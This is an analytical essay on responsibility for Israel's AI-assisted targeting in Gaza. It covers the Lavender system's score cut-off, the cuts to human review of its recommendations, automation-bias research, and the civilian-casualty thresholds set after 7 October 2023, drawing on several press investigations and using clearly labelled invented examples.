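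Perhaps nobody chose some of the traits. According to +972 Magazine, Sariel wrote in his book that people select the features at first, but the machine later identifies others on its own. Human Rights Watch similarly explained that developers set the instructions and parameters of such systems, while the algorithm's working assumptions come from the training data. It held that the owners, developers and users are still responsible, which is reasonable because they choose the examples the algorithm learns from and can exclude a trait they find unacceptable.

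One source told +972 that operatives are normally over 17 but that this "was not a condition", and that Lavender marked some minors. An engineer can set a minimum age as a rule, without the algorithm having to learn it, and apply it wherever the data include a date of birth. If the source is right, somebody either decided against such a rule or never thought to add it.

### The data scientists and their commander

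Unit 8200 had spent years reorganising around the people who build such systems. According to the Washington Post investigation in NZ Herald, Aviv Kochavi, then Chief of Staff, appointed Sariel to lead the unit in the summer of 2020, and Sariel took command in February 2021. Three people said the unit, under him and other intelligence leaders, cut Arabic-language specialists, removed several leaders considered resistant to AI and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. One of them said 60 per cent of the unit's staff were in engineering and technology roles by 7 October 2023, twice the share a decade earlier.

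Sariel also championed dividing the work among what commanders called "AI factories", at a new targets centre on the Nevatim airbase in southern Israel. Each factory designed hundreds of algorithms for particular purposes and shared their predictions up and down the intelligence chain of command. The newspaper dated Lavender's development to 2020, which fits Colonel Yoav's statement that his unit first used its target-finding tool in Gaza in May 2021.

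Sariel promoted the technology and commanded the unit that developed it, but this does not show that he chose Lavender's cut-off. He could have left that decision to a subordinate of any rank.

The reorganisation may also have affected the quality of the examples and traits. An Arabic speaker who reads a man's messages has a better chance of telling whether he is a militant or a firefighter than an engineer who sees only how often he calls certain numbers. An internal audit found that some of the unit's language tools failed to recognise important slang. Hamas operatives often used the Arabic word for watermelon to mean a bomb, for example, and an earlier system could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit. A unit with fewer linguists was plausibly worse at noticing who did not belong among Lavender's known militants, but there is no direct evidence of this. Some of the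 Post's sources may also have lost out in the reorganisation, which would give them a reason to emphasise its drawbacks.

The same investigation makes it less likely that the high command knowingly chose the cut-off. According to former officials, the daily intelligence reports did not show senior commanders whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One doubted that even the person preparing the report knew. A general who didn't know that an algorithm had suggested a name could not have said what score the name should have needed. But these officials were describing routine reports, and a general could still have approved a cut-off when the intelligence staff asked to use Lavender on a large scale.

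### Who moved the cut-off?

Colonel Yoav gave the clearest official answer in a lecture before the war. In footage obtained by +972 Magazine, he said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". "We" most obviously refers to his own data science centre, or perhaps to Unit 8200 as a whole, which would mean that the people who built the tool also set the threshold.

But he was talking about a much smaller operation. According to Ynetnews, he said that in May 2021 the system picked out the leaders of Hamas rocket units from a large pool of known militants, and that the technology helped to identify 200 targets. In the later war, Lavender marked some 37,000 people, according to four of +972's sources. A data science centre could reasonably choose a cut-off for 200 names that investigators would examine one by one, but that does not mean it still controlled the cut-off when officers in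 target operations rooms were working through tens of thousands.

The purpose of his threshold is also uncertain. The magazine added the words "at which to attack a target" in brackets, so they are its interpretation. He might have meant the score at which the software passes a name to an analyst. His next remark, that "people of flesh and blood" ultimately take the decisions, fits that reading.

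The main evidence on the cut-off during the war is the testimony of B., who served in a target operations room. He told +972 Magazine that on a day without targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors were constantly demanding more. The magazine again used brackets to explain that he meant targets with a high enough rating. It also paraphrased him as saying that lowering Lavender's rating threshold made it mark more people. Abraham, who interviewed him, probably understood him correctly, but the claim that the cut-off moved with demand comes from one officer.

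B. described 37,000 as a peak and said the total changed constantly, depending on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". At some points, he said, the military defined an operative more broadly, and the machine began to bring up civil defence personnel and police officers. His account has two possible explanations. Somebody may have lowered the cut-off score, which admitted people who resembled militants less closely, or widened the definition of a militant in the training data, which would have given police officers higher scores. An officer in a target room could lower the cut-off by changing a number, but changing the definition would normally require data scientists to retrain the model.

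According to The Times of Israel, an interviewee in *NAZA* said that Lavender identified 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers as belonging to Hamas members. This figure is larger than the 37,000 but does not necessarily contradict it, because one person can have two phones. It could also reflect a lower cut-off or a later date. If his 15 per cent margin of error refers to the phone numbers, Lavender wrongly attributed 9,000 to 10,500 of them.

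If the cut-off fell whenever a target room ran out of names, it probably changed too often for the Chief of Staff to decide each time. More likely, officers in or near the target rooms lowered it themselves, perhaps with standing permission from their superiors. Another of +972's sources said that he once added about 1,200 people to a tracking system "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had fallen, and that such decisions "were not made at high levels". He was choosing whom to track rather than setting the cut-off, so his account shows only that the military left one important decision to relatively junior officers.

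The Nation's *The Clarion Call of “NAZA”* describes some of the film's interviewees as data scientists who built the air force's targeting algorithms. So Abraham has probably spoken to people who could explain how the cut-off worked, but neither his articles nor the reviews of the film identify who chose it. The interviewees may not have known or declined to say, or the military censor may have removed the answer.

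### What a lower cut-off does

The following example is invented, except for the total of 37,000, which comes from +972's reporting. In it, the military changes only the cut-off and keeps the same model, training examples and traits.

| | Higher cut-off | Lower cut-off | Added by lowering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People marked | 20,000 | 37,000 | 17,000 |
| Militants among them | 18,000 | 28,000 | 10,000 |
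| People marked wrongly | 2,000 | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| Share marked correctly | 90% | 76% | 59% |

The number of wrongly marked people rises from 2,000 to 9,000, although the software works as well as before. The right-hand column shows the people added by the officer's decision. The software is correct for only 59 per cent of them, so for every ten additional militants, he has marked seven people who are not militants. This column is more informative than the fall in overall accuracy from 90 to 76 per cent, which an officer may think tolerable.

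A check at the higher cut-off would not reveal this. If analysts examined several hundred of the first 20,000 people and found that about 90 per cent were militants, their result would be correct for those 20,000 but would not show how many of the next 17,000, whose scores are all lower, were militants.

The example also shows how a system can seem very accurate while being wrong about so many people. Suppose 30,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million people are militants. The lower cut-off then wrongly marks 9,000 of the other 2.27 million or so. A developer could truthfully report that the software clears 99.6 per cent of people who are not militants. But non-militants outnumber militants by so much that those 9,000 people still make up almost a quarter of everyone it marks.

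Officers have a military reason to lower the cut-off. With 30,000 militants in total, the higher cut-off misses 12,000 and the lower one misses 2,000. Some of the 10,000 militants marked only at the lower cut-off may later fire at Israeli soldiers or launch rockets at Israeli towns. An officer who refuses to lower it leaves those soldiers and civilians in greater danger, but lowering it puts 7,000 more Palestinians who are not militants at risk.

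Data cannot determine how to weigh these dangers. Suppose an officer considers it *k* times as bad to mark a person wrongly as to miss a militant, and that the score is the true probability *p* that a person is a militant. He should then mark someone only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). The cut-off should be 80 per cent if he thinks a wrongful marking is four times as bad, and 60 per cent if he thinks it is one and a half times as bad. An officer who lowers the cut-off from 80 to 60 because he has run out of names is acting as if the harm to a wrongly marked person had become less important, even if he doesn't think of it that way.

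A data scientist can calculate how many people of each kind every cut-off would mark, but choosing the value of *k* is a moral, legal and military judgement on which they have no special authority. The law provides part of the answer because, as Human Rights Watch points out, it presumes that people are civilians. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at the organisation, told +972 Magazine that the technology is a problem but that how the military uses it is a matter of "human decisions".

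The reviewer in The Nation argues that the error rate is beside the point, whether high or low, because mass murder was the aim and the software only put some distance between its operators and the killing. B.'s testimony fits this argument poorly. He complained that it would be a shame to waste bombs on police officers and civil defence workers, which implies that at least some Israeli officers wanted the software to find fighters. Even if the reviewer is right about the leadership's aims, the cut-off could still have affected which families died.

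### Is a marked person already in danger?

A military source told JNS that a person's presence in Lavender neither makes him a target nor permits a strike on him. The IDF calls Lavender a database and describes no score or cut-off in its public account of the system. If analysts do investigate every name independently, the cut-off only determines how many names they investigate. A wrong mark would then mainly waste an analyst's time, and an officer might sensibly set the cut-off low to avoid missing militants.

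This is a serious argument, because the lower cut-off with careful review can produce fewer mistaken targets than the higher cut-off without it. In the invented example, if analysts at the lower cut-off catch 95 per cent of the wrong marks, 450 people who are not militants become targets. At the higher cut-off with no checking, 2,000 do.

But by this argument, the cut-off is harmless only if the analysts catch every mistake. If they catch 90 per cent at both cut-offs, 200 people wrongly become targets at the higher one and 900 at the lower. To keep the number at 200 at the lower cut-off, they would have to catch almost 98 per cent. They would also have only a little over half as long for each file, because the same staff would have to review 37,000 files instead of 20,000.

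Marking a man as a militant was formally distinct from targeting him, and nobody has produced a written rule that made a Lavender score sufficient for a strike. How much that distinction protected a wrongly marked man depended on how the analyst checked his name. If the analyst opened the file and looked for other evidence, the man had a reasonable chance of being removed from the list. If the analyst only listened to a recording to confirm that the voice was male, whoever had set the cut-off had already largely decided who would be targeted.

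## Who decided how much checking a recommendation received?

Before October 2023, Israeli intelligence officers had to build a case against each person the military meant to kill at home. They called this work incrimination. According to +972 Magazine's sources, an officer cross-checked the evidence that the target was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, found his house and contact details, and then confirmed that he was home at that moment. This was slow, but the list held only a few dozen people.

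Three people told The Washington Post, in an investigation that NZ Herald republished, that analysts had to confirm every finding in the target bank with at least two independent sources and keep the information up to date. Five said that a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target. Each Lavender prediction had to be supported by two pieces of "human-derived intelligence." The newspaper did not define the phrase, but it presumably excluded the output of another algorithm, which might have used the same phone records and made the same mistake.

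### The standard falls twice

Two of the Post's sources said that at the start of the war the military cut the requirement for Lavender from two pieces of human-derived intelligence to one. Suppose, using invented figures, that any single piece has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly supporting the case against an innocent man. Two independent pieces would both do so only 4 per cent of the time, so requiring just one would let through five times as many innocent men. Real sources are rarely so independent, since two informants may have heard the same rumour, and a second piece then adds less protection.

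The larger change came about two weeks into the war, around 21 October. Until then, +972's sources said, Lavender had been an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of its results by hand and found that 90 per cent were right, and the army approved the automatic adoption of its lists. From that point, the sources said, when Lavender marked a man as a militant, officers were in effect asked to treat that as an order. They did not have to find out why the software had marked him or look at the raw intelligence.

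Another detail in the article fits this date. During the first two weeks, officers put several thousand people into the software that tracked targets to their homes: members of Hamas's Nukhba special forces, its anti-tank operatives and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. Somebody had picked each of these groups for a stated military reason. A few weeks later, one source said, officers were putting in everyone Lavender had marked.

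The article attributes the approval only to "the army". It gives no rank, office or document, and does not say how many of the six officers described the approval or whether any of them was present when it was given. In The New Yorker's *Inside Israel’s Bombing Campaign in Gaza* (2024), an interview published later the same month, Yuval Abraham said that five of the six were not extremely senior. He also said that his reporting had not yet uncovered who authorised the protocols.

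The Military Intelligence Directorate is responsible for the standard operating procedure on identifying targets, so amending it would normally require the head of that directorate or somebody acting for him. But a commander can also tell his own staff what he will accept from them, without amending anything. Abraham told The New Yorker that the minimal check applied "in certain areas of the I.D.F.", and the Post's source on strikes without any corroboration placed them in the Gaza division. The New York Times also found that the amount of checking differed between units. An order from the Chief of Staff to the whole army would probably have produced more uniform checking. The accounts fit better with a permission that only some commanders used, or with several local instructions, though the military's leadership could have approved either.

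The two investigations could also describe successive stages. One of the Post's sources said that at the beginning of the war "they cut the work in half", which he thought acceptable in wartime, and that the trouble began when they sometimes cut all of it. Halving the work would mean using one corroborating source instead of two, and cutting all of it would match the practice that +972 described. The Post's reporting therefore supports the general account, though it may not be fully independent of +972's.

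### What the sample could measure

Checking a random sample is a sensible way to test such software, and a few hundred names are enough for a fairly precise answer. +972's sources said the sample contained "several hundred". If 270 of 300 people sampled were correctly marked, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Lavender's accuracy would be about 87 to 93 per cent. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people, so roughly 2,400 to 5,000 of them would have been marked wrongly, with 3,700 as the central estimate. A sample of 900 with the same accuracy would narrow that range to about 3,000 to 4,400.

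The officers who approved the lists therefore had a reasonable idea of how many mistakes they were accepting, if the sample measured what they needed to know. There are several reasons to doubt that it did.

The first concerns what counted as correct. According to the article, the sample was used to test whether Lavender had identified a person's "affiliation with Hamas". B., the senior officer, described the remaining 10 per cent as people who did not belong to the military wing. These are different tests, because a clerk in a Hamas-run ministry is affiliated with Hamas but is not a fighter. If 30 of the 270 people whom the checkers counted as correct were such clerks, only 240 of the 300 people in the sample, or 80 per cent, would have been lawful targets, and the expected number of errors among 37,000 people would double to 7,400. Another of +972's sources said the boundary was vague even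 to those who worked with it. He asked whether a man counts as an operative if he helps Hamas without a salary, or if he left the organisation years ago.

The reliability of the check also depends on which sources the checkers used. They could have caught many of the software's mistakes by reading intercepted messages and informants' reports, but would have repeated some of them if they mainly consulted the records that Lavender had used. B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or somebody else. A checker who found a militant's name listed beside the phone and looked no further would have counted its new user as correctly identified.

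The result also applied only to the cut-off score in use when the staff drew the sample, not to the people whom a lower cut-off would add. It would have gone out of date as the war changed people's habits. A second sample in November would have shown whether the 90 per cent still held. There may have been one, since B. referred to "internal checks" in the plural, but the article describes only the first. At the 15 per cent margin of error that The Times of Israel quoted from *NAZA*, Lavender would have wrongly marked 5,550 of the 37,000 people.

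The officers who gave the approval chose to treat a 90 per cent success rate as a reason to stop checking. It could have been a reason to keep analysts at work, since one file in ten concerned the wrong man and further checks might have found the error. One source said that under the resulting protocol "mistakes were treated statistically". An officer who could not be sure that the machine was right about a particular man went ahead because it was usually right.

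### Twenty seconds and a man's voice

The remaining check was of the target's sex. Officers assumed that Hamas and Islamic Jihad had no women in their military wings, so if Lavender marked a woman, it had probably made a mistake. B. said he listened for whether the voice was male or female, spent 20 seconds on each person at this stage, and did dozens of these checks a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

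The 20 seconds is B.'s estimate of his own practice. Many articles have since reported it as the time the Israeli military spent on each target, which is more than he claimed. Other sources also described the male-only check. +972's article attributes it to its sources generally, and one of the Post's sources said that at certain times it was the only corroboration required. Neither newsroom could say how many of the strikes followed such a check.

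The check could catch only one kind of error, a woman marked as a target. At its measured error rate of 10 per cent, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and the check would have removed only the women among them. A male nurse with a militant's old phone would have passed the check, as would a man who shared an operative's name and nickname. Nobody has said whether the people who measured that rate counted wrongly marked women in it. If they did, the check lowered the rate somewhat, but it made no difference if they had already excluded women.

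It is also a little unclear whether B. was the second officer in the military's procedure, who could rely on an analyst's earlier examination. If he was, twenty seconds would be less alarming. But he said his unit had put thousands of people into automated systems and "didn't go through them one by one", and he mentioned no earlier review by anyone else.

### Was there time to do more?

The usual defence of a short review is that a longer one was impossible. The Conversation cited a Middle East Eye report in which an Israeli intelligence source said it was "not feasible at all" for people to review every target the software generated. One of +972's sources argued more narrowly that verifying a senior commander was worth an officer's time but verifying a junior militant was not, because there is no time in war to incriminate everyone.

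The Post's figures allow a rough test of this. It reported that the target factory had about 300 soldiers working around the clock in the early days, and that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel took between three minutes and five hours. The table applies different review times to all 37,000 people. It assumes that each of the 300 soldiers worked eight hours a day and only vetted names from Lavender, which overstates the labour available.

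| Time per person | Total work | Time for 300 people |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | About 40 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | Just over 6 hours |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | About 15 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | About 77 days |

The number of names alone does not explain why each got 20 seconds. The intelligence source was probably right that a full incrimination of the old kind would have occupied the whole staff for months, but an hour per person would have taken them about two weeks. Even if only a third of the soldiers were free, they could have given every name 20 minutes in that time, enough to open the file and look for a second source. B.'s account also supports this. If "dozens" means 24 to 99 people, then at 20 seconds each he spent between 8 and 33 minutes a day on the check. He had other work, and he described superiors shouting for more targets, so he may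 not have had an hour to spare.

It would explain the short review only if there was also a deadline. Somebody had decided that the list should be usable within days, and that officers' time was better spent locating people and preparing strikes than establishing who they were. An analyst on a shift could hardly have decided that for the whole unit.

The staff may also have been unsuited to the work. In October 2026, Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* relayed testimony that Haaretz had gathered from former intelligence personnel. A veteran identified as A. (not necessarily the A. of the Lavender article) said that reservists who had never served in intelligence came to the Target Administration Division from all sorts of places and sat looking for the least important targets. He said that anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook became a target. The Post's source in the Gaza division said that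 the soldiers who attacked without corroborating Lavender's predictions were poorly trained in using it.

A.'s account suggests that people could choose targets carelessly even without software, which complicates the usual picture of software making a careful process careless. A reservist who marks a man because of a flag on his Facebook page is using weaker evidence than Lavender did. Removing the software from such an office would have reduced the number of names, but the people there would have been no better at judging who was a fighter. His testimony is also relevant to the IDF's written rules, which require the analyst who identifies a target to be trained and authorised to do so.

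### Review of the Gospel's recommendations

Much less is known about how analysts checked buildings. Under the IDF's rule, the analyst must independently examine the basis of the Gospel's suggestion, look at other relevant sources, and explore the suggestion thoroughly before an authorised intelligence officer approves the target. Noah Sylvia noted in RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* that press reports described a smaller role for the analyst, who confirmed the target before it went to the commander.

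The Post reported a range of three minutes to five hours across both systems but did not say which targets took longer. Nobody has described an equivalent of the male-only check for the Gospel. Analysts can check more about a building than about a person from a distance, because satellite images can show a rocket launcher or freshly dug earth, while membership of an armed group usually cannot be seen. But when the Gospel recommended a house because a militant lived there, the recommendation depended on whether the militant had been correctly identified. An analyst who confirmed the address but not the identification would have left the more doubtful part unchecked.

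### What experiments on automation bias have found

Automation bias is the most common explanation for hasty review. Writing for RUSI, Sylvia attributed checks of under a minute to automation bias, pressure for quantity and analysts' fatigue. Psychologists have studied automation bias for decades, mostly in aviation and medicine.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to war, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People with no experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to rely on it too heavily, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. Reliance also depended on whether the experimenters had described the adviser as tested or highly competent. The participants were ordinary members of the public with no lives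 at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to an intelligence unit. But a reservist with a week's training, who has just heard that Lavender scored 90 per cent in a test, is in much the same position as the participants who were most prone to over-rely on AI.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested how well experience protects radiologists from wrong suggestions. The researchers gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong, even though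 they had the image in front of them.

The order of the suggestions resembles B.'s account, in which officers checked at first, in case the machine was confused, and stopped once they found that it was "getting it right" most of the time. After a run of correct results, people learn to see checking as a waste of effort. That is a fair conclusion about the average case, but it is dangerous because the next result may be wrong.

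Two older experiments suggest that superiors can reduce automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft with a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. When the aid recommended something wrong, the students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it. In a follow-up published the next year, *Accountability and automation bias*, the same researchers told some participants that they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer such errors. Automation bias is part of human psychology, but its strength depends partly on what people's superiors ask them to justify. If an officer has to defend his number of targets at the end of the shift, but never the identity of any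 of them, somebody has given him the wrong incentive.

### Misplaced trust or instructions?

The two explanations differ on who set the standard for review. If analysts had orders to investigate every name but came to trust the software too much, the standard drifted to a level nobody had set. The developers would then have had the most influence over who became a target, because everyone accepted their software's output. If analysts had instructions to check only the target's sex, whoever issued those instructions set the standard, and the analysts' trust in the software hardly mattered.

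Drift and instructions should also leave different evidence. Trust grows at a different pace in each person, so drift would shorten review times gradually and by different amounts among colleagues, and supervisors might not notice. An instruction has a date and specific content, and a person who wants to check more than it requires knows that he is exceeding it.

Most of the testimony describes an instruction to limit checking. The sources date the approval, connect it to a particular test and agree on the minimum check it still required. Abraham told The New Yorker that intelligence officers "were told" that a woman flagged by the system must be a mistake and that they could incriminate a man without going into depth. He also said that some of his lower-ranking sources thought the protocol so outrageous that they checked more than it required. Their behaviour is hard to reconcile with automation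 bias as the main cause of the limited checking, because they distrusted the output and knew what the rule let them skip.

It also shows that the approval was a minimum standard. A conscientious analyst could still open a file, and the Post reported that analysts could double-click a prediction to see the information behind it. The amount of checking therefore depended partly on the individual analyst. Abraham's own accounts differ on how often analysts did more than the minimum. In their 2026 essay for +972 Magazine, he and Rachel Szor wrote that intelligence personnel played their part with virtually no acts of refusal or resistance. Checking a file for longer is a much smaller act than refusing an order, so both accounts may be true, but the essay suggests that few analysts did the extra checking.

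The officers knew about the errors, which is a second reason to doubt that automation bias was the main cause. A person affected by automation bias does not notice that the machine is wrong, but the officers who adopted Lavender's lists had measured how often it was wrong. The source who defended the practice said the military was willing to accept the margin of error, with the risk of attacking people by mistake, "and to live with it". This knowledge also matters in law. Opinio Juris argued that killing someone solely on the output of such a crude model would be reckless and criminal, and recklessness usually means taking a risk that one is aware of. An officer who had seen the result of the sample therefore has a weaker excuse than an analyst who believed the software was almost never wrong.

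Trust in the software still played some part, but perhaps among officers higher up the chain of command. B. said he had much more faith in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine "did it coldly". This is a serious argument, because analysts who were grieving and angry in October 2023 may have been poor judges of whether a stranger was a terrorist, and a consistent procedure could in principle have protected some Palestinians from them. But calculating that a man resembled a militant did not establish that he was one, and the soldiers who carried out the remaining steps were the same grieving people. If the officers who read the sample reasoned as B. did, their confidence in the software would explain why they gave the approval, but they would still be responsible for that decision.

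The wish to remove human checking also predates the war. Yossi Sariel, Unit 8200's commander, wrote in his book of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. He argued that no number of people could produce enough targets in a day during a war. He insisted that a human would still decide whether to attack. But a unit whose commander regards human review as an obstruction is unlikely to build software that forces an analyst to slow down, for example by requiring him to enter a second source before it accepts a name. Such a safeguard is technically simple, but nobody has reported that Lavender had one.

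### The written rule

The IDF says none of this was permitted. In April 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024), it said its analysts are ordered to independently verify that targets comply with international law and the IDF's own restrictions. In its public account of the procedure, it adds that tools such as Lavender cannot be the sole basis for identifying a target "regardless of how accurate they are". That rule excludes the reasoning +972's sources described, because under it a sample showing 90 per cent accuracy, or even 99, could not have justified adopting the lists.

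If the rule was in force in October 2023, there are a few possible explanations for the testimony. The witnesses may be wrong about what their superiors required, and the IDF told the New York Times that it knew of no cases in which units had relied on Lavender alone. A commander may have set the standard without the authority to do so, by authorising a practice that the procedure forbade. Or the Military Intelligence Directorate may have granted an exception, or read its own rule loosely. A loose reading is plausible because the published summary sets no minimum time or number of sources, and requires an "independent" examination without defining one. An officer under pressure could have persuaded himself that listening to a man's voice counted as an examination independent of the software.

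Deciding between these possibilities would require comparing the text of the procedure on 7 October 2023 with its text a month later, and seeing the report on the sample, which someone must have received. The IDF says it reviews and updates the procedure as needed, but it has not said whether it did so that month.

Officers did some checking after the 20 seconds. B. said that once he had confirmed the target was a man, there was permission to bomb him, "subject to an examination of collateral damage". If Lavender had marked the man by mistake, an officer was by then likely to question only the number of civilians around him.

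## Who decided how many civilian deaths a strike could risk?

The New York Times traced the rise in the civilian-harm threshold to an order Israel's military leaders issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, while Hamas fighters were still inside Israel. The order authorised mid-ranking officers to attack thousands of sites in Gaza and to risk up to 20 civilians in a strike, according to Ynet's summary of the investigation, *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*. Ynet attributes the order to "a senior IDF command" but does not name that command or give the officers' exact ranks.

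In earlier wars against Hamas, senior command usually kept the power to approve strikes. Officers approved most strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be harmed. They sometimes accepted up to five civilian casualties, but rarely ten or more. The new limit was 20, and less senior people could now approve strikes under it.

The order also widened the range of people whom officers could attack at home. *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza assault*, a Reuters report published by GMA Network, said that the military could now strike rank-and-file militants when they were among relatives and neighbours, not only when they were alone outside. +972 Magazine's sources had said that "the army" extended its category of human targets to every member of Hamas's armed wing, but they did not say who ordered this. The 1 p.m. order suggests that the military leadership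 ordered it within hours of the attack.

A senior officer told the New York Times that the military had believed Israel's existence was in danger. It also feared an invasion by Hezbollah, the armed movement based in Lebanon, and wanted to carry out thousands of strikes quickly, which was impossible if senior commanders had to approve each one. This is a good reason for delegating on 7 October, but a weaker one for keeping the same limit after Israeli forces had regained control of their own territory. Ynet dates the first tightening of the limit to November.

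### A daily limit that lasted two days

At 10:50 p.m. on 8 October, the military leadership issued a second order, under which all strikes in Gaza combined could put no more than 500 civilians at risk each day. Two days later the military removed this limit, and officers could then approve as many strikes as they considered lawful.

Military sources told the newspaper that the cap had been a precaution to limit the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, worried that mid-level officers might have understood it as a quota of deaths they were allowed to cause each day. The drafters may have meant the cap as a restraint, and officers may still have taken it as a sign of what their superiors would tolerate.

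The daily cap of 500 expected deaths was strict for the number of targets being struck. The military counted 2,687 targets in the first five days, or about 537 a day. At that pace, the cap would allow an average of slightly less than one expected death per target, and 25 strikes at the limit of 20 would use up the whole day's allowance. If the cap had stayed in force, planners would have had to strike less often or choose targets with fewer people nearby.

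In its January 2025 reply to the newspaper, the IDF argued that the law of armed conflict limits neither the number of lawful strikes nor their pace. That is correct, because proportionality applies to each attack separately. But a hundred officers could then each accept 18 expected deaths, or 1,800 altogether, without any of them having to consider the total. The daily cap was the only reported rule that required anyone to consider it.

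### Strikes on Hamas commanders

Strikes expected to kill more than 20 civilians went to more senior officers for approval. Ynet reported these officers approved some attacks on Hamas leaders knowing that each could endanger over 100 civilians. A wire story in Country News, based on the same investigation, said the high command had approved such attacks on a few occasions and put the number of civilians at risk at "as many as 100".

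The IDF wrote that it had never authorised an attack that "only sought to eliminate a single Hamas commander" and was expected to endanger more than 100 people. It acknowledged striking senior figures who were with lower-ranking militants at essential military sites, despite the risk of multiple casualties. The denial does not rule out a strike expected to endanger exactly 100 people, or one expected to endanger more if it was also meant to destroy a tunnel.

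On 31 October 2023, Israeli aircraft bombed the Jabalia refugee camp to kill Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. In testimony to Haaretz, relayed by Common Dreams, a veteran called D. said the military knew Biari was underground but not which building he was under, so it decided to bring down several occupied buildings above his tunnel. It did not try to evacuate them because he might have escaped. Another veteran, A., said the decision went to the Chief of Staff because intelligence officials expected hundreds of civilian casualties. The military itself calculated that the attack would kill or wound roughly 100 people.

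The +972 investigation had already linked this strike to an authorisation to kill as many as 100 civilians, according to a report on Nordot, a news aggregator. Two newsrooms' sources therefore give about the same number for the same attack. That number is also just within the level the IDF says it never exceeded.

Airwars, the conflict monitor whose data Kingsley used, recorded between 126 and 143 civilians reported killed in the strike and another 280 injured. That is about four times the casualties the military had calculated. Planners may have had no good way to predict how many buildings would fall once the tunnel collapsed. But if A. and D. are right, the Chief of Staff had at least two assessments to consider, and the intelligence officials' assessment was more accurate.

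### What did a limit of 20 allow?

According to Common Dreams, two of +972's sources said the army decided in the war's early weeks that it was permissible to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for every junior operative Lavender marked. This fits the New York Times's account of the 1 p.m. order, which has the same upper figure, covers an overlapping period and also concerns low-ranking fighters. The witnesses and the military dispute what the number allowed an officer to do.

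The witnesses describe a standing permission. GreatReporter's *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* quotes an interviewee in *NAZA* as saying that "Twenty NAZA became the benchmark", that these were official orders, and that his colleagues killed lower-ranking Hamas members "without a second thought". The last phrase is the most important because an official order could have set either kind of threshold, but an officer who doesn't give a strike a second thought is not weighing its proportionality.

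The IDF says the thresholds determine only how senior the officer approving a strike must be, and that every commander must still judge whether each strike is proportionate. On this account, the New York Times was wrong to suggest that the high command had given officers "sweeping authority" to endanger 20 civilians in every airstrike.

*Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*, an essay on the American national-security site The Cipher Brief, gives the fullest legal defence of this position. Its writers had contributed to a report for the Jewish Institute for National Security of America after a visit on which the IDF briefed them. They argue that a threshold has no bearing on whether an attack is lawful, since a strike can be disproportionate below the threshold or proportionate above it.

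In their view, the threshold is a precaution because it passes the decision to a commander with more experience and a wider view of the war as the danger to civilians grows. Even for a proportionate strike, a commander acting within his limit must take every feasible measure to reduce the harm, and the legal test is whether his judgement was reasonable in the circumstances. The writers also argue that armies routinely delegate such decisions in large ground wars. Israel was sending up to five divisions, about 100,000 troops, against 35,000 to 40,000 fighters.

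The argument is right about the law, but it is a stronger case for having a threshold than for raising one. If requiring a general's approval for dangerous strikes protects civilians because generals have better judgement, then letting less senior officers approve strikes expected to kill between six and 20 people removes that protection from strikes that used to have it. The writers accept that the IDF allowed tactical commanders to carry out attacks with higher expected civilian casualties than before. They think the scale of the war justified this, and they see keeping any limits at all as a sign of restraint.

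A hypothetical strike illustrates the change. Planners expect a bomb to kill a low-ranking Hamas fighter at home in a four-storey building, along with 18 civilians.

| | Before the order | After it, as the military describes it | After it, as the witnesses describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs? | A senior commander, if anyone | A mid-ranking officer | A mid-ranking officer |
| What must he weigh? | Whether killing this fighter justifies 18 deaths, and whether another weapon or hour would reduce them | The same | Whether 18 is below 20 |
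| What if the estimate rises to 21? | The senior commander reconsiders | A more senior officer decides | A more senior officer decides |

Before 7 October, this strike would probably not have happened, because the estimate was far above what officers usually accepted and the military did not normally attack such a man at home. After the order, the officer could approve it without calling anyone. If he followed the law as the IDF describes it, he would have to ask what this fighter's death would achieve. Killing a man who directs rocket fire at an Israeli town might save many lives, but 18 deaths are much harder to justify when the target is an ordinary fighter asleep in his flat.

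He might not know how many of the 18 were children. *NAZA* criticises the military's estimates for not separating children from adults. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026), the IDF replied that the law protects all civilians regardless of age, and that commanders who knew children were present had cancelled, postponed or replanned strikes.

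If officers did weigh each strike, they should often have refused to kill junior fighters even when the estimate was well below 20 civilian deaths. The military could support its account by publishing how many such strikes officers refused in October 2023. Without those figures, the best available evidence is officers' recollections of their colleagues, which are mixed. About a dozen people told the New York Times that some of those involved in the bombing became much less strict about military protocols after the massacre, while other commanders worked hard to follow them.

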